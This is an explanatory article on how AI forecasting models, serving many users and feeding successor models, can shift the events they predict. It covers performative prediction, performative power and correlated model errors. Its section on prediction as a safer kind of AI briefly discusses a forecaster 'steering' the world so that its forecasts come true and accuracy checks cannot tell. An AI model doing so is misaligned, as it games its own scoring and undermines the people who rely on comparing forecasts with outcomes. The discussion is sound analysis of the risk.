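# Estimating the combined influence of a forecasting model that answers many users and feeds its successors

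## How one forecaster can move events through many readers

A forecasting model is an AI system that gives probabilities or estimates for future events, such as a candidate's chance of winning or the number of cars a company will deliver this quarter. Most of the forecasting models that people use in 2026 are general language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, with extra software around them. Many of the events they forecast depend on what people do, and some people act differently because of a forecast they see. One reader's change of plan rarely alters an election or an oil price, but several million readers acting on the same forecast might. A forecast published on the open web can also influence later forecasts. Economists have worried about a version of this problem since the 1920s, when their concern was business-cycle forecasts.

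### What people ask forecasting models

The extra software, which developers call a scaffold, takes the language model through a long research routine, with search tools, a series of prompts and rules for when to start further copies of the model on parts of the question. Scott Alexander described one such run on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in July 2026. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections like the common cold, and he asked FutureSearch, a commercial forecasting system, how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and gone through 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources and a list of reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's timetable left little room for trials and approval, and few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The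 run cost $8. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with one of the best measured forecasting records) gave 5 to 10%.

The same service from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, so only a few institutions bought it, for a few questions. The customers for AI forecasts are already more varied. A co-founder of Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the fastest to buy; another start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, now has a tool called Autocast that takes almost any question a user types in.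 In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania used it to estimate the chance of a war between the United States and China.

These are still specialist products, while general chatbots have the mass audience. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts the chatbots only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Accuracy against human forecasters

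A reader has more reason to act on a forecast if the forecaster has a good record, and the record of the best AI systems improved quickly in 2026. On 5 September, for the first time, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he told the Hindustan Times that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is a loose test, though, because the humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world and the questions all resolve within about four months.

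Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points a question. Metaculus reported that the gap in spring 2026 was 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 94% of such tournaments. This does not prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, so the near-tie is evidence about the best bots and only weak evidence about an average one.

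A second benchmark supports the same conclusion, though its human comparison is weaker. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters had last given predictions in 2024, and the institute used extrapolation to cover the time since then. It concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that comparing AI with old human forecasts is not the same as live competition. This objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots. On that evidence, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with top humans on short-range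 questions.

Decision-makers mostly care about conditional questions of the form "if we do this, what happens?", but much less is known about these. The AIs of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about it in November 2026.

The start-ups also report profits, though these figures are self-reported. One of Preseen's founders says his AI turned $35 into almost $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, and FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. When Alexander asked the Preseen founder whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money. If he is right, the AI's bets removed the mispricings they exploited, which is a small influence on prices but not yet on the events themselves.

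### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use "performativity" to mean the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions have this influence. A forecast must reach someone to have it, and publishing a forecast may make the predicted event more or less likely.

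A self-fulfilling forecast moves the outcome closer to what was predicted, and a self-negating forecast moves it further away. If a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the site displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier.

If ŷ is the published forecast and y is the outcome that follows it, the outcome is a function of the forecast, y = R(ŷ). The response slope is how far y moves when ŷ moves by one unit. It is positive for a self-fulfilling forecast, negative for a self-negating one, and zero for a forecast that doesn't affect the outcome, such as the forecast of an eclipse.

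Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a bridge at rush hour takes 45 − 0.5ŷ minutes, where ŷ is the time shown on an app. The response slope is −0.5. If the app shows 20 minutes, drivers crowd onto the bridge and the crossing takes 35. If it shows 40, many stay away and the crossing takes 25. If it shows 30, the crossing takes 30, so 30 minutes is the self-consistent forecast, the one that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

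It was an open question whether a forecast could still come true after people reacted to it until 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds continuously to the forecast. The proof can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The outcome's response to the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

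Without continuity, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose every driver takes the bridge only if the app forecasts a crossing of less than 30 minutes, and the crossing takes 40 minutes when everyone uses the bridge and 20 when no one does. A forecast below 30 minutes then leads to a 40-minute crossing, and a forecast of 30 or more leads to a 20-minute one, so no forecast can be right. Real drivers differ in their patience, which smooths out the jump.

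Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem, because more than one of them may come true. Depositors stay calm if they believe a forecast that their bank is sound, but start a run if they believe a forecast of one. Either forecaster would look accurate afterwards. One of Alexander's own questions may be an example. He asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and got 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen, while the movement he belongs to was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. If those numbers had driven the campaigners away, the treaty would have become less likely and the forecasts would have looked better. Alexander admits to an "uh oh" moment, but he wasn't driven away, because he decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at.

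A forecaster who wants to publish a self-consistent number has to know R, which describes what would happen if each possible number were published. This is a causal question about the forecaster's own effect, so a good record on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that a model can answer it.

### Many readers, and later models

A forecasting model gains influence first by having many readers. In the bridge example, suppose 2,000 extra cars add ten minutes to the crossing, so one extra car adds about 0.3 seconds. If the app's operator changes only one driver's answer, the crossing time changes by at most that 0.3 seconds, which is the per-answer effect. The aggregate influence is the ten-minute change that results when the operator changes every driver's answer and 2,000 of them switch routes. An audit that examined one answer at a time would find only the per-answer effect, which is too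 small to seem worth reporting.

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the activity it described. He concluded that economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. He was concerned with a single central forecast of the whole economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a machine-learning model instead acts through many individual predictions, each of which changes one person's behaviour, and that these changes add up to a shift in the population. An operator's performative power is how far it could shift a population in this way. A chatbot with forecasting ability can influence events in both ways, since it can give a million people a private answer to the same public question.

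Morgenstern also remarked that a forecaster with a monopoly is in a different position from one with many competitors. A monopolist's mistake moves everybody the same way, whereas a mistake in one of several independent forecasts moves only its own readers, and other mistakes may offset it. It is hard to say how close forecasting in 2026 is to a monopoly, because there are many start-ups but most build on the same few frontier models. Human experts are no longer a wholly separate source of forecasts either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research and to supplement their own analysis.

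The second route is through later models. Many AI forecasts are now on the open web. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and written reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of human experts. Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question of a public contest for 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026). Such forecasts can end up in a successor model's training data or in another forecaster's search results. During a tournament, Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots cannot copy them.

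A successor model can also learn from outcomes that earlier forecasts altered. The simplest example is an app that each day shows yesterday's actual crossing time. On the bridge above, a first forecast of 20 minutes leads to a crossing time of 35, which becomes the next forecast and leads to 27.5, then 31.25, and so on towards 30. The error halves each day. If the response slope were steeper than −1, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for retrained models. They showed that, under certain conditions on how the model's errors are measured, repeated retraining converges on a stable model as long as the data do not shift too much with the model. That stable model need not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, because the new data are always consistent with the model that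 helped to produce them.

### Prediction as a safer kind of AI

AI safety researchers have often proposed that an AI that only predicts would be safer than one that acts by sending messages, running code and spending money. A predictor returns a number, a person decides what to do about it, and anyone can later compare the number with what happened.

Both safeguards get weaker if the forecasts move events. The person who decides sees only one answer, whose effect is negligible, and not the million others. The later comparison fails because a self-fulfilling forecast comes true even if the event would not have happened without it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve a low error: learning, which fits the model to the world as it is, and steering, which changes the world so that the model fits it better. An accuracy score does not separate the two. All of this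 can happen without the model having any aim of its own, and whether scoring could give it a reason to steer is a further question.

Still, a predictor can affect events only through readers who are free to ignore it, so it has far fewer ways to act than a system with a bank account. How strong the safety case remains therefore depends on how many people listen. Alexander doubts that the public will. He writes that every day he sees clever people who work with AI post claims they could have corrected by briefly consulting a chatbot, and he expects forecasts to fare little better. Traders do listen, since they pay for the answers. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets. This is his guess about his own product, based on some of his customers using it for trading decisions.

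## Choosing which influence to estimate

A model's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if something about the model had been different. The same model can seem irrelevant or decisive depending on which change the estimator imagines. Shevlane guesses that AI forecasting has a small impact on markets, but he leaves open whether he is comparing today's markets with ones in which one trader got a different answer, every trader did, or Mantic had never existed.

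In an invented example, 100,000 drivers in one region ask the same forecasting model whether the petrol stations will run dry this week. If the forecast is 30%, they buy what they would have bought anyway. If it is 60%, one in five buys 30 extra litres. The stations hold 500,000 litres beyond normal demand, so they get through the week unless extra buying uses that up.

### One answer, all the answers, or the whole model

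Raising one driver's answer from 30% to 60% adds 6 litres to expected purchases, because it creates a one-in-five chance that the driver buys an extra 30 litres. This per-answer effect is 0.0012% of the spare stock. Raising all 100,000 answers adds 600,000 litres, which is 100,000 more than the stations can spare, so they run dry and the aggregate influence is the whole shortage.

Comparing with a world without the model is harder, because the estimator has to guess what the drivers would have done. Suppose half of them would have read alarming news stories and reacted exactly as they do to a 60% forecast. They would have bought 300,000 extra litres without causing a shortage. Compared with that world, a model that gives everyone 60% adds 300,000 litres and causes the shortage, while a model that gives everyone 30% prevents 300,000 litres of panic buying. The same 30% forecast would seem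 to have no effect if the estimator compared it with other forecasts instead.

The model also answers people other than the drivers. A fuel wholesaler might ask it about the same shortage, get a forecast of 60%, and bring a delivery forward. If the extra tankers carry more than 100,000 litres, the stations stay open. An estimator who changes only the drivers' answers would miss this effect.

Which comparison to use depends on the decision. An operator choosing between two versions of a forecast needs the aggregate influence, and a regulator deciding whether to allow the service at all needs the effect of the whole model. The per-answer effect is the right quantity when one reader controls the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death for a hospital patient. The doctors may then withdraw life-saving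 treatment, and the patient dies. In the paper's opposite example, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, and the staff prevent the readmission by arranging follow-up care. A single answer can change the event in both cases, so an audit of single answers would detect the influence.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined performative power with digital platforms and competition law in mind, but their formula fits any algorithm with many users:

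```
P = sup over f in F of  (1/|U|) × Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]
```

The sum runs over every person u in U, and the symbols mean the following:

- U is the population of interest, and |U| is the number of people in it.
- z(u) is whatever the estimator wants to know about person u as things stand, such as the litres of petrol that u buys.
- F is the set of changes the operator could make to its algorithm, and f is one of them.
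- z_f(u) is what would be true of the same person if the operator made change f.
- dist is a measure of how far apart the two are. For litres it can be the plain difference, ignoring the sign.
- E is the expected value, which averages over chance.
- sup, short for supremum, picks out the change in F with the largest average effect. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that no average effect exceeds.)

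In the fuel example, switching everyone from 30% to 60% changes the average driver's purchases by 6 litres, so P is at least 6 litres per driver. P would be higher if F contained a change with a larger effect. For example, the operator might also be able to publish 95%, and more drivers might react to that. A value of P therefore means little without the list of changes it covers, and an experiment that tests only one change gives a lower bound on P.

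P is an average distance per driver, which is not quite the aggregate influence on an event. It would still be 6 litres if only 1,000 drivers used the model, so the estimator has to multiply it by the number of drivers and compare the total with the spare stock. Increases and decreases also both count as positive distances, so they can't cancel. If a 60% forecast led half the drivers to buy 6 litres more and the other half to leave the car at home and buy 6 litres less, P would still be 6 litres, though total demand would be unchanged.

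The choice of units also affects how large an influence appears. As a test case, Hardt and colleagues used an estimate by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam of what an advertisement gains from appearing first on a search page instead of second. The gain was 0.0048 clicks per display, or about one extra click per 200 displays. Since an advertisement in second place got only about 0.023 clicks per display, moving to first place increased clicks by 21%.

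The theoretical part of the same work shows that an operator has the most power when it can treat each person differently. A public forecast gives every driver the same number, and some drivers will hardly react to it. A chatbot answers in private, so its operator could in principle give each driver whichever number would move that driver most. The proof assumes that people respond with perfect rationality to a yes-or-no decision about them, so for forecasts it supports the direction of the effect but gives no estimate of its size.

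### The search-engine calculation

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this measure to estimate how much of another website's traffic Google can redirect. The question came from a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

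The researchers could not alter Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, hide the shopping boxes and advertisements, or combine these changes. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 45,625 usable clicks. When the extension swapped the first two results, the click rate of Google's top result fell from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. Moving that result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The largest loss, 66%, was between pages that hid the boxes and advertisements and kept the top result first, and pages that showed them and moved it down one place.

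To get from clicks on a page to a website's traffic, they imagined a rival comparison site and multiplied four numbers:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | 0.8 |
| Share of those that arrive while the site is among the top two results | 0.7 |
| Loss of clicks for a site in first place | 0.66 |
| Adjustment, assuming that the average loss over both places is a fifth smaller | 0.8 |

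The product, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, is about 0.30, so Google could redirect roughly 30% of the site's traffic.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues present this as both a thought experiment and a conservative lower bound. It is conservative about what Google might do, because the experiment tested only small demotions, while the Commission's case concerned demotions of several places. The inputs are less conservative. The 0.7 is a supposition, though the first 0.8 is close to a real figure, since Google supplied up to 82% of the traffic to comparison sites in the European Economic Area in 2012 (the year is from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner). The 66% comes only from searches that brought up a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total, so it depends on fewer than 2,000 clicks by people the researchers recruited personally. Replacing it with the 44% from the plain swap lowers the answer to about 20%.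 The click effects are probably sound, because the Commission had found a loss of similar size for a two-place demotion in Britain.

The same structure can apply to a forecasting model, with reach in place of Google's share of referrals, and uptake and the size of each person's reaction in place of the lost clicks. Influence is the product of these three factors, so it is large only if all of them are. A model that millions of people consult but ignore has little influence, and so does one with 50 devoted readers, unless those readers control a lot of money.

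The multiplication also assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another person does. This matters because the extension changed pages one at a time, whereas Google would change them for everybody. Hardt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an effect measured on individuals gives a lower bound on performative power. The assumption is reasonable for clicks, because people searching the web rarely see what others click on.

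It is less reasonable for petrol. The number of litres a driver sets out to buy might depend only on that driver's own answer, at least on the first morning, but whether the driver finds any petrol also depends on everybody else's answers, which statisticians call interference. Once queues form, drivers who never asked the model will see them and join. So the search-engine method can support the figure of 600,000 litres, but establishing that the stations run dry also requires knowing the spare stock and how people react to a queue.

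### A straight-line response

The estimator needs the response function, y = R(ŷ), to go from purchases to the event. This function gives the outcome y for a published forecast ŷ. Its simplest version is a straight line, y = a + sŷ, where s is the response slope and a is the outcome if the published forecast is zero. Setting y equal to ŷ gives the self-consistent forecast, a/(1 − s). For the bridge, a was 45 minutes and s was −0.5, so the self-consistent forecast is 45/1.5 = 30 minutes, as found before.

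In another invented case, y is the percentage of a region's petrol stations that run dry, and 6% would run dry if the published forecast were 0%. The table shows the self-consistent forecast for several slopes, and what happens if a forecaster starts by publishing 0% and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast. The outcome can't go below 0% or above 100%.

| Slope s | a/(1 − s) | Forecasts that repeat the last outcome |
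|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | jump between 0% and 6% for ever |
| −0.5 | 4% | close in on 4% from both sides |
| 0 | 6% | reach 6% at once and stay |
| 0.5 | 12% | climb to 12% |
| 0.9 | 60% | climb slowly to 60% |
| 1.5 | −12% | climb to 100% |

As the slope s approaches 1, the self-consistent forecast becomes very sensitive to s. The forecast is 43% at a slope of 0.86, 60% at 0.9, and 100% at 0.94. An estimator who measured the slope as 0.9 ± 0.04, which is precise by the standards of social science, would still know very little about how many stations will close.

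Feedback also amplifies the effects of small outside events. If a late tanker raises a from 6 to 7 and the slope is 0.9, the self-consistent outcome rises from 60% to 70%. That is ten times the direct effect, because each rise in the forecast leads to more buying, which raises the forecast further. For a slope of s, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s).

A negative slope shrinks the effect. At −0.5, the late tanker adds only two-thirds of a point because the higher forecast deters some people. A self-consistent forecast exists for every negative slope, but using each outcome as the next forecast won't converge to it if the slope is steeper than −1.

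For slopes above 1, the formula can give an impossible value, such as −12% of stations. The line then has no self-consistent forecast in the possible range, and the outcome rises to its ceiling. If a is negative, the formula gives a tipping point instead. For example, if a = −20 and s = 1.5, forecasts below about 13% lead to no closures, and the formula gives 40%. A forecast of exactly 40% comes true, but 41% leads to 41.5%, then 42.25%, and eventually 100%, while 39% leads down to zero. Forecasts of 0%, 40% and 100% would all prove correct.

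The line doesn't give the effect of the whole model, because a is the outcome when the model publishes a forecast of zero, which can differ from the outcome when there is no forecast. The slope s measures the combined response of all readers. If 100,000 people react equally and independently, changing one person's answer by one point moves the outcome by only s/100,000.

Treating the effect as linear is an assumption, though sometimes a harmless one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a linear formula for a seller's revenue on a platform, with a baseline plus a fixed amount if the platform's model picks the offer for promotion. The prediction there is only yes or no, and a line can pass through any two points, so the assumption is harmless. But a probability can take many values, and people may ignore a rise from 5% to 15% but react strongly to one from 45% to 55%.

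*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a decision maker who adjusts policy in proportion to a forecast. If the decision maker reads the forecast as what would happen without any action, the forecaster's best choice is to publish something else, even though the reaction is linear. That model has a single reader with a known kind of rule. With millions of readers, the forecaster would have to know the average reaction and whether the outcome keeps rising steadily as reactions add up, which it doesn't in the fuel example.

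### Why small answers can have a large effect

Each answer's effect equals only 0.0012% of the spare stock, which is negligible, but the effects of 100,000 answers add up to 120%. An operator defending the 60% forecast therefore can't infer from the small effect of each answer that the model had no real influence on the shortage.

An auditor can fix this mistake by multiplying the per-answer effect by the number of answers when the outcome changes in proportion to that number, but not when the outcome depends on a threshold. The stations run dry once 16,667 drivers have each bought 30 extra litres. A forecast of 60% produces about 20,000 such drivers, give or take a hundred or two if they decide independently. If one driver's answer is changed back to 30%, at most one buyer drops out, and the stations still run dry because more than 3,000 surplus buyers remain. The per-answer effect is 6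 litres on fuel bought but practically zero on the shortage, and multiplying the latter by 100,000 still gives practically zero. Changing all the answers would prevent the shortage, but an auditor who tested each answer separately, even with perfect measurements, would conclude that the model had no effect on it.

The average response slope is also well above 1 here. Raising the forecast by 30 points takes the chance of a shortage from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, a slope of about 3.3 over that range. A small disagreement about whether the true chance is 30% or 60% can therefore determine whether a shortage occurs.

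When the threshold is uncertain, we can again multiply the effect of one answer by the number of answers. Suppose the spare stock is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million litres. Each answer that adds 6 litres of demand then raises the chance of a shortage by 0.0006 percentage points, whatever the total so far, and 100,000 answers raise it by 60 points. The effect of one answer is the chance that it is the one that empties the stations. An auditor who knows the stock only roughly should therefore average over its possible values before concluding that a single answer has no effect.

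Readers' reactions can also have thresholds. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a public forecast starts to organise behaviour only when it is prominent enough for people to know that others have seen it. It gives the example of a market price that rose from 19% to 50% in about a day, which publicly turned an unlikely scenario into a plausible one. It predicts self-fulfilling effects mainly where no rival source, such as polls or expert consensus, gives people a different number to coordinate on. If there is such a threshold, a response slope measured while few people are watching a forecast could be far too low once everybody is.

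The argument from negligible answers does hold if the question is about one answer, such as whether correcting a single driver's forecast would have saved the stations. It also holds for the whole audience if the total is small compared with the margin. If 10,000 drivers had asked instead of 100,000, a 60% forecast would have added 60,000 litres, or 12% of the spare stock, and the stations would have stayed open unless something else had already used most of the rest. It can hold even for a very large audience if the answers push people in different directions, so that one driver's extra litres offset another's savings.

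## How alike the answers are, and how many people follow them

In the fuel example, no station runs dry if half the drivers get a forecast of 60% and half get 30%, because that adds only 300,000 litres to demand. If every driver instead uses one model, which is equally likely to give all of them 60% or all of them 30%, extra buying still averages 300,000 litres a week. But it is now 600,000 litres in half the weeks, which causes a shortage, and zero in the rest.

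### Counting independent opinions

The usual measure of how alike two forecasters are is the correlation, r, between their errors. It is 1 if the errors always rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose N forecasters make errors with the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of N terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

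```
variance of the average  =  σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N
effective number         =  N / (1 + (N − 1)r)
```

The average of N independent forecasts has variance σ²/N, so the effective number is how many independent forecasts would give an average with the same variance as the actual group's. It approaches 1/r as N grows. If r is 0.5, a million forecasters count as no more than two independent ones. If 100,000 drivers each get a separate answer and r is 0.01, their answers are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

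Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such limits as "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The equal-correlation assumption is crude, but it works well for human economists. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) tested it against the actual averages in a long-running US survey of professional forecasters. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, they report a near-perfect fit and find that adding forecasters brings little further gain after the first five to ten.

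The same arithmetic applies to the answers. Suppose three models each serve a third of the drivers, and each gives 60% half the time and 30% the other half. Two models at 60% add only 400,000 litres, so a shortage happens only if all three give 60%.

| Correlation between the models' answers | Effective number of models | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
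| 0.75 | 1.2 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the models are as likely to agree on the high number as on the low one.)

Real models don't have equal shares of the audience. If H is the sum of the squared shares, the effective number is 1/(H + r(1 − H)). With shares of 60%, 20% and 20% and a correlation of r = 0.5, it is 1.4. A model with more than five-sixths of the drivers could empty the stations on its own.

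Similarity also makes it harder to hold one operator responsible. If all three models would give 60%, withdrawing one changes little, because its users would get the same number from a rival. Each operator could then correctly claim that its own product made little difference, even though the stations ran dry because of the number all three gave.

### Three models on 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this for forecasting. It reports three studies by a single author. In the first, Spiro put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had no search tools, and the prompt asked for a number without an explanation. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

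The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation for each of the other two pairs was about 0.75, giving a mean of 0.77. Some outcomes were probably in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. The mean hardly changed, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula above gives 1.2.

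These figures overstate how alike the models are, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. Suppose two people answer every question with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately, and half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but whenever an event happens, both errors are lower by one. The outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to each error and the random number contributes 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, nearly as high as for Spiro's models.

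The models may still be similar, and Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. If the Metaculus crowd's forecast contained everything that anyone could have known at the time, its mean squared error of 0.084 comes entirely from unpredictable outcomes, which add equally to every forecaster's errors. Subtracting 0.084 from the models' error variances and covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' departures from the crowd, or 1.5 effective models out of three. The assumption is crude, especially since the models may have seen some of the outcomes, but 0.5 is a more sensible starting point than 0.77 for estimating how similar these three models are.

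Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between individual human forecasters. But Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among models that human teams built to forecast US COVID-19 cases. This is a fairer comparison because those errors also share an outcome, and it suggests that expert teams working from the same data are not very independent either.

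### The test for transfer into human forecasts

In a second study, Spiro tested whether human forecasters had moved towards the models after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move in the models' direction (r = 0.20, p = 0.007), but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the coefficient on the models' forecast was 0.023 (p = 0.36). Taken literally, this means that a model forecast ten points above the crowd's raised the crowd's forecast by about a quarter of a point.

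This is weak evidence of no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of the estimated size. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.063, and the number of questions needed rises with the square of the improvement in sensitivity. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the paper's own figures imply roughly 1,300.

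The models whose forecasts Spiro used did not exist in February 2023, so nobody on Metaculus could have consulted them. The crowd was also unusually accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.16 to 0.18 for the three models, so it had little reason to copy them. The result therefore can't rule out an effect on ordinary users.

The third study compared patterns of bias across five subject areas, such as health and technology. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate events in the same areas where the models later did (r = 0.87). For questions that resolved afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but a correlation over five points is very unstable, only 60 questions came from the later period, and a permutation test gave p = 0.92 for the change. Shared outcomes can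 also produce a correlation, because when several events in one area unexpectedly fail to happen, both people and models appear to overestimate events in that area.

### Newer models and other tasks

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Mantic, tested newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting. Each model had research material to work from, and the test set was 113 questions from Metaculus. The researchers compared the forecasts themselves instead of the errors, so a shared outcome could not inflate the similarity. Comparing forecasts is also better for measuring influence, because people react to a forecast whether or not it is right.

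GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while those from Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model differed more. When Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, although it was only the third most accurate model. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because forecasts from the other models could replace the missing ones. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so their ranking is more reliable than their sizes.

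Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reaches a similar conclusion with 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. A statistical method that learned to combine the forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) but not to more accurate ones (−0.08). With only 15 models, the 0.48 could be chance. The models also had no search tools, and on questions that resolved after their training ended, their average forecast had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. It is hard to know how much these models' error patterns reveal about the products that people consult.

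The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses exam-style questions instead of forecasts. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues had studied the hypothesis that systems with shared components, such as the same base model, produce similar outputs. Kim and colleagues confirmed that models from one company or with one architecture make more similar errors, but they also found that accurate models were more alike even after allowing for company and architecture. If this carries over to forecasting, competition between developers will not by itself make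 the answers more diverse. Models with search tools may be even more alike, since they can find the same pages, including one another's forecasts.

### Different answers from the same model

Two people who put the same question to the same model don't always get the same number, because language models choose their words partly at random. In the 2026 paper *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool reduced the mean squared error from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs were independent, a single run would typically land about ten percentage points from the model's own average for that question.

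Ten points is a lot to one driver but makes almost no difference to the total. Across 100,000 drivers, the answers that are too high offset the ones that are too low, leaving the model's average answer, which may itself be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows this with 2.5 million answers by 15 small open models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

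These errors share a true value, just as Spiro's share an outcome. But Fortuna and Bertalanič also removed the models' shared tendency to guess too near the middle of the range, and the average errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed a team's error by about 1% at most. The answers scattered independently around the same wrong value, and a higher temperature only widened the scatter.

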